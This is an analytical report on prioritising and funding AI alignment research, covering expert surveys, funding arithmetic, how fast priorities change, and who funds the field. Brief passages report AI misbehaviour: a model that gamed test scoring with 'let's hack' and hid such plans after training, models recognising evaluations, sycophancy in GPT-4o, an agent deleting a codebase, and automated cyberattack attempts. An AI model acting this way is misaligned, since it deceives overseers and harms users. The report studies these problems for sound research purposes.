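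Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers in 2024 which directions they found promising. Respondents most favoured evaluations and interpretability, then methods for adjusting today's models, then having AI solve the problem, and lastly theory. They also generally thought the field wasn't on track to solve alignment and current research didn't cover the plausible approaches well. The survey is therefore a weak reason to put all the money into their favourites, since they were choosing from a set they considered inadequate.

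The 2025 expert survey again favoured evaluations over theory, but its respondents disagreed sharply about mapping a model's circuits, a central part of interpretability. McLean's earlier interviews showed some sign of this disagreement, with six interviewees naming interpretability as a top direction and two opposing it. The surveys asked different people different questions, so it isn't clear that anyone changed their mind. McLean also interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so this influential group had no chance to reply to the several interviewees who criticised it.

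In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind disagreements about AI risk. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their beliefs formed two clusters. On the "controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives to protect themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

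The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
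| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column probably reflects only seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. The clusters show which beliefs tend to go together, but they don't divide respondents into two distinct groups. The professions differ by less than half a point on self-preservation.

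Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But familiarity with another basic concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself), had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Even that link may arise partly because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Respondents also read a short article, which for most of them was about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. One article is a weak test, but the organisers of an alignment survey shouldn't count on a briefing pack to produce agreement.

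In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but respondents agreed much less about what the problem is.

### What averaging does to two opposed views

A simple calculation shows what a funder loses by following an averaged ranking. Suppose there are two views of the problem, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of being right. Each view implies that a different agenda is best, and that agenda is worthless if the other view is right. Suppose also that results grow with the square root of spending, so doubling an agenda's budget increases its results by about 41 per cent. Spending the whole budget on the right agenda produces 1 unit of results.

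If the first agenda receives a share *x* of the budget, the expected result is 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*). This is highest when the funder divides the money in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, 0.36 to 0.16, which gives about 69% to the first agenda and 31% to the second.

| Split between the agendas | Result if the first view is right | Result if the second view is right | Expected result |
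|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 69 to 31 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

An averaged ranking correctly puts the first agenda on top, but a funder who backs only that agenda gets 0.60, compared with 0.72 from splitting the money 69 to 31. The exact split hardly matters, since an even one gives 0.71. This is reassuring because nobody knows the true probabilities, and a head count of researchers partly reflects who received the questionnaire. If the funder had the two probabilities reversed, the 69 to 31 split would still give 0.67, compared with 0.40 from backing only the first agenda.

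The advantage of splitting the budget can disappear when agendas are indivisible. If each needs at least 70 per cent of the budget to achieve anything, the 69 to 31 split produces nothing, and the funder should give everything to the first agenda and accept 0.60. Two rival telescopes are in roughly this position. But if only the second agenda has a minimum cost, splitting remains worthwhile until that minimum reaches about 85 per cent of the budget. A funder should therefore find out each agenda's minimum cost before treating minimum costs as a reason to fund only one.

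Beliefs about harm can change the result much more. Suppose the first agenda would do as much harm if the second view is right as it would do good if the first view is right. Its expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while the second agenda's stays at 0.4, so the ranking reverses and the best split becomes 20 to 80. The 2025 expert survey couldn't have detected this, because respondents who thought the research useless and those who thought it dangerous would both have given it the lowest rating for importance. An alignment survey should ask separately whether more money for an area could make things worse, and how.

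### Does agreement favour safe, easily described work?

A common objection to ranking by consensus is that original ideas lose to work that everyone understands and nobody dislikes. Berg and colleagues suspect that this has happened in alignment. They think researchers like evaluations and interpretability because these offer visible, measurable and prestigious short-term progress. Dai similarly thinks that when leaders find a problem obscure, researchers and funders probably do too, and so neglect it.

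Adding a third agenda to the example shows how this could happen. Suppose it would achieve 65 per cent as much as the right agenda whichever view is correct. Neither camp ranks it first, but it has the highest average, at 0.65. A funder who supported only this compromise would do worse than one who split the money between the two camps' favourites. But if the benefits of all three add up, the best portfolio gives the compromise 45 per cent of the money, more than either favourite, and achieves 0.97. Work that everyone finds fairly useful therefore deserves generous support, but not all the money.

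The survey evidence for the objection is mixed. Theory did badly in both 2024 and 2025, as the objection predicts, but possibly for good reason. Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and Garriga-Alonso said past theory-only projects had not worked very well. Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no highly capable models to experiment on, but by the time of his interview he too thought the best work was empirical. Berg and colleagues also have an interest in the matter, because their company, AE Studio, wants to pursue neglected approaches. They say so openly, and expect that respondents would have put most of those approaches in the unpopular theory category.

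Popular work can also be risky. Interpretability received the most votes in McLean's interviews, although some interviewees considered it a speculative bet because neural networks may have no structure people can understand. But it is easy to describe, and almost anyone can see the appeal of looking inside a model to check whether it is lying. Consensus may therefore favour ideas that are easy to explain over ideas that are likely to work.

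A better test would be to check how often researchers come to value agendas they once dismissed. One of Dai's readers asked for examples of such agendas and suspected that many neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason". Dai replied with a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years, and said that some had become easier for others to recognise but many had not. Until somebody checks such a list systematically, funders can't tell how much good work a consensus ranking would miss.

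### Publishing the disagreement

The easiest remedy is to publish the spread of ratings beside the average, as the 2025 expert survey did. A funder can see from a wide spread that an area has both keen supporters and critics, but not why they disagree.

Separate rankings for each view of the problem would explain more. The views below would produce very different lists.

| Researcher | View of the problem | Work favoured |
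|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Alignment may be as hard as the Apollo programme | Interpretability, scalable oversight, control, and studies of models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned |
| Garriga-Alonso | Alignment of current models is basically solved | Cooperation between AI systems, checks on what data centres are running, and forecasts of what future models will be like |
| Dai | The worst problems are the ones that leaders don't notice | Making obscure problems easier to understand |
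| Critch (in 2020) | Aligning one system with one user isn't enough | Accountability, interpretability, and methods for making decisions as a group |

A survey could ask every respondent to rank the agendas several times, each time assuming that a different view of the alignment problem is right. Somebody who thinks alignment is easy can still say which research would matter most if it were hard. This would separate disagreements about the problem from disagreements about the research. A funder could then weight each list by how likely it thinks the underlying view is, and an agenda near the top of every list would be a fairly safe choice. The survey would need to cover only a few views, because each one adds a round of questions and experts tend to ignore long questionnaires.

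Minority reports would be a better way for a committee to record disagreement than a questionnaire. Members who couldn't accept the main ranking would write a short alternative, with costs, and say what evidence would change their minds. Critch's 2020 scores are close to this, since he set them with almost no deference to other researchers and warned that this made them more erratic. The drawback is that open criticism can give politicians an excuse to spend nothing. Alignment funders who have already set aside the money need public agreement less than they need to know where the ranking might be wrong.

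A funder could also reserve part of its budget for dissenting agendas, but the right amount isn't obvious. If a view has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the square-root calculation gives its agenda only about 1 per cent of the whole field's spending. If other funders have already put ten times this funder's budget into the majority's agenda, the same calculation gives the dissenters about 13 per cent of this funder's own money. With a 40 per cent chance of being right, they would get all of it. This is a good argument for AISI's policy of looking for areas that the field underrates, even if AISI thinks the field is probably right.

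The main ranking committee shouldn't choose which dissenters to fund, because it would pick the ones it finds most agreeable. A funder could instead let several people with different views each award a small sum without anyone else's consent. The funder should expect some of these grants to look foolish.

### The optical and infrared astronomers

Astronomy's most encouraging precedent is the agreement that optical and infrared astronomers reached on their recommendations for the 1990s survey, after earlier failures to agree had lost them some of the facilities they needed. The survey recommended two eight-metre telescopes, one in each hemisphere, and both were well into construction when Bahcall wrote about it several years later.

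Bahcall doesn't explain what the astronomers had disagreed about or how their panel settled it. International partners also helped pay for the telescopes, so agreement among American astronomers wasn't the only reason the projects went ahead. But his account suggests that researchers in a divided field can learn to agree after they have seen the harm their disagreement causes.

The astronomers' case is only a partial precedent for alignment. The optical and infrared astronomers presumably agreed on what a telescope was for, and they had some room for compromise because they could recommend two. As far as Bahcall reports, none of them thought a rival's telescope would be dangerous. They also had to share the telescopes, whereas most alignment projects can go ahead separately.

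The astronomy precedent fits best where alignment researchers need something that none of their groups could afford alone. Hubinger might want a secure facility for testing advanced models so that he could look for hidden misalignment, while Garriga-Alonso might want it to learn what future models will be like. They could both support it without agreeing on how hard alignment is. Dai might still object, because if the facility's work reassured politicians about a model, that model could be released sooner.

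## Would a ranking of alignment research stay current long enough to use?

A detailed ranking of alignment research would probably stay useful for a year or two, and a list of the questions behind it would last somewhat longer. Astronomers can spend two years on a survey because it guides the next ten. Since early 2025, alignment's main questions have changed little, but researchers have changed their minds about several methods. An alignment committee that also took two years would deliver some of its advice too late.

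### Two years and six doublings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how fast they are improving. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI systems. They fit a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system takes.

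In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80 per cent success. Anthropic gives roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At that rate, task length doubles six times during a two-year survey, making it 64 times as long at the end as at the start. The increase is about 52 times if the doubling time is 4.2 months, but only 11 times if it is seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

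Faster exercises have less of this problem. The table assumes a four-month doubling time.

| Exercise | Time taken | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy survey | About 24 months | 64 times |
| 2025 expert survey, from first consultations to publication | About 7 months | 3.4 times |
| 2026 Singapore report, from meeting to publication | About 2 months | 1.4 times |

The measure is least reliable for the most capable systems. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a system completes nearly every long task, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. A horizon 64 times as long as 16 hours would be about six months of full-time work, and METR would need new tasks to test for that. *The 2026 Singapore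 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns of consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability on real work.

Longer tasks can make a research priority obsolete only by undermining something it depends on. Human review of a system's actions, for example, gets weaker as the work becomes harder to follow. Researchers designed debate for that situation, so longer tasks make it more relevant. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on whether a model's written reasoning is honest, which METR's time horizon doesn't measure. A committee would learn more about when its ranking was going out of date by checking each agenda's assumptions than by tracking the time horizon.

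### What changed between the two Singapore reports

The two Singapore reports, written 14 months apart, give a better idea of how fast priorities change because they share some authors and follow a similar plan. The table compares *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from May 2025 with the July 2026 edition.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Society's resilience to AI failures and misuse | One paragraph at the end of the part on control | A fourth part of the report |
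| AI agents | Passages in several sections | Sections on safe agents, on agents that deal with one another, and on the institutions they need, plus a companion report |
| Models that anyone can download | A paragraph on resisting tampering | A separate section |
| Models that recognise a test | A brief mention | A major obstacle to safety testing |
| Scalable oversight | A research priority | Still a priority, with a warning that it may increase risk |
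| Measurement science, model editing, model organisms, and corrigibility | A heading for each | No headings |

The fourth part is only partly new. Its longest section, on monitoring how AI spreads and how people use it, grew out of material that the 2025 version had put under "control". The emphasis changed because misuse and malfunctions had increased, and the 2026 version concluded that prevention alone wasn't enough. It also said much more about agents, which companies had deployed widely in the meantime.

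Most of the rest remained, often in the same words. Both editions cover specification, interpretability, debate, loss of control and secure facilities for outside testers. Both conclude that current systems can't yet cause a full loss of control. An alignment funder who had planned around the 2025 edition's main topics would have had little reason to make a new plan.

A funder who had planned around methods would have had more to reconsider, because the most promising way to protect downloadable models changed between 2025 and 2026, even though the problem stayed the same. In 2025 the writers reported that a few dozen steps of further training could often remove these models' safeguards, and they thought evidence on the effects of harmful training data was mixed. By 2026 they could cite an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten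 times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added afterwards did.

The writers also became more doubtful about two popular agendas. In 2025 they said interpretability offered a unique way to assess what happens inside a model, although it still had to beat simpler methods. In 2026 they were unsure how much unique practical value it had. They warned that scalable oversight could help developers build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor, a concern similar to Wei Dai's about research that speeds up releases.

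The missing headings are harder to interpret. A model organism is an AI system that researchers deliberately build with a known flaw to test whether safety methods can find it. In 2025 the Singapore writers called this work important and cited a survey that found too little of it. In 2026 it had no heading, and the list of key updates doesn't explain why. Evan Hubinger was still recommending such studies in November 2025, so the missing heading doesn't show that the field had lost interest. Corrigibility, the study of how to build systems that people can correct or shut down, also lost its heading, although "interruptibility" is one of ten principles in the new companion report on agents.

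A funder who tidies a list of priorities too often may cut an unfashionable subject and lose the people who noticed a problem first. For example, the 2025 writers mentioned that models may behave differently when they infer they are in a simulation, but only in a passage on agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason. A year later this behaviour was a major problem for testers, and agent foundations had disappeared from the headings.

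### The expert survey's top five, 19 months later

The 2025 expert survey closed in March of that year, long enough ago to check its ranking against later events. All five of its top areas still look important. The developments below come from the 2026 Singapore report.

| Rank | Area | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities | New models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent |
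| 2 | Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse |
| 3 | Tests for deception and situational awareness | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested |
| 4 | Monitoring of agents | Companies deployed many more agents, and in July 2025 one of them deleted a software company's entire codebase |
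| 5 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | Anthropic detected an attempt in September 2025 to use its models for largely automated cyberattacks |

The experts' judgment also held up for research on interactions between several AI agents. O'Brien and colleagues noted that this research consistently ranked highly, and the Singapore writers gave it its own section the following year.

This is a good result for a small survey, but not a very demanding test. The areas are broad, and anyone following AI in early 2025 might have guessed that cyberattacks and agents would matter more. We also can't tell from events whether forecasting deserved first place or fifth, because all five areas could be important even if the order were wrong.

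The work needed within an area also changed. Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether Claude Opus 4.6 was aligned. A funder who had responded to the survey by paying for more tests of the same kind would have been funding the right area, but through a method that was becoming less useful.

The survey's scope excluded some later problems because its threshold for severe harm suited catastrophes better than harms to individual users. In April 2025, a month after the ratings closed, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to agree with users, including about harming themselves. Mental health is now one of the policy areas in the Singapore report. Better ratings would not have fixed this, because the experts were answering a question about a different kind of harm.

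Nobody can fully test the tractability ratings yet, because they were predictions about the following two years. The earliest run until December 2026 and the last until March 2027. Researchers could later check how much money each area received and what resulted from it. That would start to build the kind of track record for alignment that cost evaluators in astronomy rely on. O'Brien and colleagues hope to update their survey closer to real time, but without a check like this, faster updates would mostly show whether experts had changed their minds.

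### A twenty-year plan from 2019

A longer plan, covering AI research as a whole, has already faced a harder test of whether it would stay current. In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), published priorities for the next two decades of American AI research. CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* called for systems that combine several kinds of intelligence, interact meaningfully with people and understand their own learning. It also recommended shared national infrastructure for academics to do this research.

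The consortium was right about several of the field's needs. It said that progress in AI was inseparable from computing power and very large datasets. It also warned that university researchers had little or no access to valuable resources inside companies, such as the neural network behind AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Alignment researchers have much the same complaint about today's most capable models. The consortium also worried that overly simple tests would produce "illusory progress" that didn't carry over to the real world.

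It was much less accurate about how AI systems would acquire general knowledge. It proposed an Open Knowledge Network, a vast public collection of structured statements about people, places, events and ideas, based on the databases that large companies had built for products such as search engines. Google's contained about a billion entities and 70 billion statements about them. The consortium expected a public version to support the next wave of AI, from personal assistants to robots.

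Companies instead trained large language models on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and the models picked up a great deal of general knowledge without anyone first arranging it as a database. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, little more than three years into the twenty-year plan. The consortium had wanted better ways to extract knowledge from text, but partly to keep the network up to date. Funders who followed this recommendation closely would have worked on a real problem but backed a method that mattered much less than expected.

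The roadmap also contains a good argument against changing course too often. CRA points out that speech recognition took four decades of research, mostly at universities, before it was ready for the market. The basic ideas behind modern neural networks date from the 1980s but needed decades of further work and faster computers. A committee that revised its ranking every year could easily have dropped neural networks while they were out of favour.

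### When AI does part of the research

AI systems could also change how much alignment research costs and how long it takes. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. The 2026 Singapore writers report that developers now use AI throughout their organisations, including to automate safety evaluation and oversight.

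Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave questions from unpublished research to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the work wasn't specifically about alignment. But they suggest AI may speed up experiments well before it can judge which findings are worth having.

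Suppose a three-year agenda consists of 70 per cent coding and experiments and 30 per cent choosing questions and judging results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the agenda takes 37 per cent as long, or about 13 months. If having to check the AI's work also doubles the time people need for the second part, the agenda takes about two years.

Now suppose another three-year agenda is 80 per cent conceptual work. The same technology shortens it only to about 30 months, even if no extra checking is needed. Two agendas that cost the same when a committee compared them would now differ in cost by more than a factor of two, so a ranking based on progress per pound could reverse without any new discovery about alignment. The more expensive agenda might still deserve the money, since perhaps only people can do it and cheap experiments could attract other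 funders.

Checking could be especially difficult in alignment. Both Singapore reports describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed tests without solving the intended problems. According to the 2025 edition, when the developer trained the system to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. An automated researcher could exploit a flawed measure of safety in the same way, and the field has no agreed measure of progress to give it.

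The 2026 writers want developers to track how research effort is split between people and AI, and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. These figures would help a survey committee revise its cost estimates. For now, a committee should probably give a cost range for any agenda that depends heavily on experiments, and say how much of the work it expects AI to do.

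### Three ways to keep a ranking current

Both the roadmap and the Singapore reports support ranking questions and leaving methods open. Grantees could also then abandon a failed technique without losing their place in the funder's plans. But some questions are too broad to help a funder choose. A funder who wants to know how to supervise systems more capable than people still has to decide between debate and some other approach. The National Academies also doubted that anyone could rank the questions of a whole discipline on scientific grounds alone.

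A more specific question might avoid some of this trouble. For example, the question "How can evaluators build tests that a model doesn't recognise as tests?" is narrow enough for a committee to judge progress on it, and it would still be relevant if any particular test failed.

Yearly revision would allow a ranking to include methods, but it would take a lot of experts' time. If a full review took 100 people ten days each, for example, it would use 1,000 working days. That is about four and a half full-time researchers for a year, more than the three people who work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Recruiting experts every year might also be harder, since only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the 2025 expert survey took part.

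Frequent rankings can also change by chance. In the 2025 survey, a single expert's rating could decide which area came first. Repeating such a small survey every year would move areas up and down the ranking even if nothing had happened in the field. A funder could avoid reacting to some of these chance changes by adjusting its budget only after a large shift or the same shift two years running, but it would lose some of the speed that yearly revision was meant to provide.

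The other option is to name events that trigger a review, much as the decision rules in a decadal survey do for costs and budgets. A committee might begin with these:

| Event | Decision to reopen |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator can no longer trust its tests of a leading model | How much to spend on new kinds of test |
| Leading models stop reasoning in words that people can follow | Whether to keep funding chain-of-thought monitoring |
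| A safeguard for downloadable models survives determined attempts to remove it | Whether to move money from research to adoption |

The first of these has arguably already happened, with Apollo's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's time horizon would be a poor trigger for now, because it is unreliable in the range where a committee would need it. News of an accident may also be a poor one. The 2026 writers say that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Those incidents are a reason to make developers use existing methods, but they may not change what researchers should study next.

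Triggers would take fairly little staff time. Five people could each spend a day a month watching for them, or 60 working days a year in total, and ten specialists could review one affected area in perhaps another 100 working days in total. Grantees would know in advance which findings might end their funding. The drawback is that researchers whose salaries depend on chain-of-thought monitoring have little reason to run the experiment that would discredit it, so the funder should pay somebody else to run it.

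The table compares the three approaches, using the same invented figures and assuming that a committee reviews its questions every three years.

| Approach | Expert time per year | Stability for grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Rank questions, leave methods open | About 330 days | High, because they can change methods |
| Revise the whole ranking yearly | About 1,000 days | Low, because priorities may change several times during one doctorate |
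| Review after named events | About 60 days, plus 100 for each review | High until an event occurs |

A funder can combine the first and third approaches using less than half the expert time that yearly revision takes, as long as no more than one trigger occurs in a typical year. It can also protect grantees by letting existing grants run their full term. If grants last three years and a third of them end each year, a new ranking would immediately affect only a third of the budget. That delay would be a problem for urgent work, so the funder might keep some money uncommitted for it.

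## Who would commission, write and follow an alignment survey?

Philanthropies would probably have to commission an alignment survey, because they are the largest source of money for this research outside the AI companies. The National Academies have the most experience running such surveys, but they recently cut a sixth of their staff and are in a dispute with the White House. No funder would be obliged to follow the result. If current forecasts are right, one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, will spend more on AI safety in 2026 than the other main philanthropic funders combined, so a survey it ignored would have little effect.

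### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

The fullest overview of these funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly through its own research |
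| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A small team under Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Focuses on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Organised rounds, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money |
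| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Calls aimed at academics |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Individual grantmakers decide independently |

These totals cover AI safety in general, including policy work, and some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give to one another. The 2026 figures are even less reliable. Longview's is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion will go to AI safety. Even so, Coefficient's lead is too big to be an artefact, since it gave over 70 per cent of the money counted in the digest for 2025.

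Coefficient's technical safety team, the part closest to alignment, made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* by MATS, which runs fellowships for AI safety researchers. In July 2026 Coefficient promised even more, $160 million, to a single new non-profit, Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

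Public funders work on a much smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has £27 million for its Alignment Project, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the £27 million. AISI announced the first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Several researchers from the AISI team that ran the fund, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have founded Resolution. It isn't clear whether this is connected to the change in AISI's plans.

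Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports its own programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

In the United States, the NSF would be the obvious public sponsor, as it is for astronomy. But the American Institute of Physics reports that the agency has lost over 30 per cent of its staff since Trump took office. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees it. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) quotes one of them, the biologist Roger Beachy, who feared that a new board might take orders from the administration, though he said it was too early to know. The NSF could still contribute money to a survey, but other funders would be unwise to depend on it.

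AI companies contribute mainly by paying their own safety teams, and this spending is hard to estimate. Some also support outside researchers. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service.

### How funders choose now

None of these funders appears to publish a ranking of research areas, and several take care not to imply one. AISI says some areas in its agenda are more detailed than others mostly because its staff and collaborators happened to work on them. The agenda groups questions by academic discipline and runs roughly from theory to experiment, so applicants can't infer AISI's preferences from the order either.

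AISI's reviewers screened the first applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI's staff on their budgets, plans and explanation of how the research would help, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This process compares proposals thoroughly, but only the relevance test has much to do with how important a research area is, and most serious alignment proposals would presumably pass it.

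Schmidt Sciences publishes a new agenda with its call for proposals. The 2026 version, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims:

- to understand and forecast misalignment in the most advanced systems
- to develop tests and remedies that still work in unfamiliar conditions
- to oversee systems with superhuman abilities, and to reduce the risks when many AI systems interact

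The agenda lists more than 30 "prioritized questions" under these aims, in no order of priority. They include interpretability, debate, control and monitoring a model's written reasoning, so they exclude very little. Schmidt will also consider proposals that match none of the questions if they serve one of the aims. The agenda is more helpful where it identifies what kind of work is missing. For example, Schmidt notes that most research on supervising superhuman systems has been theoretical, and asks for experiments now that models are capable enough to test the ideas.

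Coefficient's staff do something closer to a survey. They write assessments of a possible project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. MATS says each section of a call for proposals usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many people. Survey panels do much the same work, so a good survey could save Coefficient's staff some effort and give smaller funders research they couldn't do themselves. Schmidt's AI safety programme, for example, has two staff by the digest's count, compared with 70 at Coefficient.

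### Could the National Academies run it?

Coefficient has already paid the National Academies for one research agenda, their 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems. The Academies list two company employees on the study's committee, from IBM and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. That was reasonable for a study of physical systems such as vehicles, but an alignment survey would need people who know the most advanced language models.

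The Academies' other relevant project is a short paper on securing AI systems. The paper will draw partly on a public discussion at the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience. As the Academies describe the task, it includes considering "promising research directions" but not ranking them or estimating their cost. Neither project has therefore given the Academies practice at choosing between alignment agendas.

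The Academies are also short of people. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, describes what happened to the National Research Council, their operating arm, in 2025:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Total spending | From $205 million to $189 million |
| Spending on direct work, such as committee meetings and staff | Down 14% |
| Spending of NSF money | Down 27% |
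| Spending of NASA money | Down 20% |
| Federal contracts | More than 50 lost |
| Staff | From 1,200 to 1,000 |

The Academies aren't close to insolvency. The National Academy of Sciences had a $3.6 million surplus, helped by higher membership dues, more donations and a hiring freeze. A spokesperson warned that a fall in one year's spending doesn't measure how many awards the government ended, because awards often last several years.

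A philanthropy could replace the missing federal money for one study more quickly than it could replace experienced staff. Randy Schekman, who chairs another of the Academies' studies, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even activities that private donors largely pay for.

The political dispute began with climate science. On 19 July 2026 Trump ordered federal officials to investigate the Academies for possible suspension or debarment, which would bar them from new federal contracts and grants. Callen and Robbins (2026) warn in *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan* that the order could have real consequences. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that the Academies agreed in August to review how they had produced a chapter on climate science. The dispute was still going on at the end of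 September, when Federal News Network discussed it in *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026).

Debarment would be disastrous for a new astronomy survey, which depends on NASA and NSF funding. It would matter less for an alignment survey with private sponsors, who could keep paying the Academies. But those sponsors might reasonably worry that the Academies would avoid conclusions likely to anger the White House, such as a call for more research on when to delay a model's release.

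### Two proposals for Washington

U.S. Congress' *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) would give the National Academy of Sciences a different job, setting up a grant programme for safe AI models and safety research. The bill, H.R. 6402, is before the House of Representatives, where Kevin Kiley of California introduced it in December 2025. The Academy would first consult industry, government and academics, invite public comments, and publish guiding principles for the programme.

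Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Academy would have to send Congress a detailed proposal that identifies areas needing more research, suggests a budget and number of grants, and explains how to judge whether grantees achieved what they promised. The last requirement is a good one because alignment has almost no record of what past funding produced. But the bill provides no money. It also assigns the work to the Academy's "Director", though its head is a president, which suggests that nobody had worked out the details with the institution.

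In early 2026, AIP listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. At the start of September, it was still with the House science committee, according to Policy Soup's page on the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

The Academy already distributes some grants and fellowships on behalf of others, so the idea has some precedent. The bill would also solve the problem of getting a funder to follow the list, because the Academy would be following its own. But an Academy that chose the priorities, awarded the grants and judged the results would have no outside body checking its work, whereas astronomers can blame NASA when it departs from a survey.

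Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes something closer to a regular survey. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the NSF would report every year on progress in making AI reliable and secure, and identify the most important unsolved problems. A consortium under the NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would then bring together government, universities and AI companies to work on them. Companies would supply computing credits and access to their models in return for early access to the results, the right to use them commercially, and help from researchers paid with public money.

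This would suit a fast-moving field better than a ten-year plan, and agencies could start under existing powers by redirecting 5 to 10 per cent of their AI research money. But the proposal predates most of the NSF's losses. The ranking would also come from the administration, so a change of president could change the priorities even if the science stayed the same.

### An international committee

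A committee on the Singapore model would not depend on any one government. But the contributors to the Singapore reports only met briefly and commented on drafts. A survey committee would need members who could spend months comparing costs and evidence, and someone would have to pay for their time and employ staff to support them.

AISI's coalition is a possible starting point. Its 16 backers come from several countries and have already agreed to support a single fund. Coefficient, the most important funder, isn't among them, so the coalition would still have to persuade it to join.

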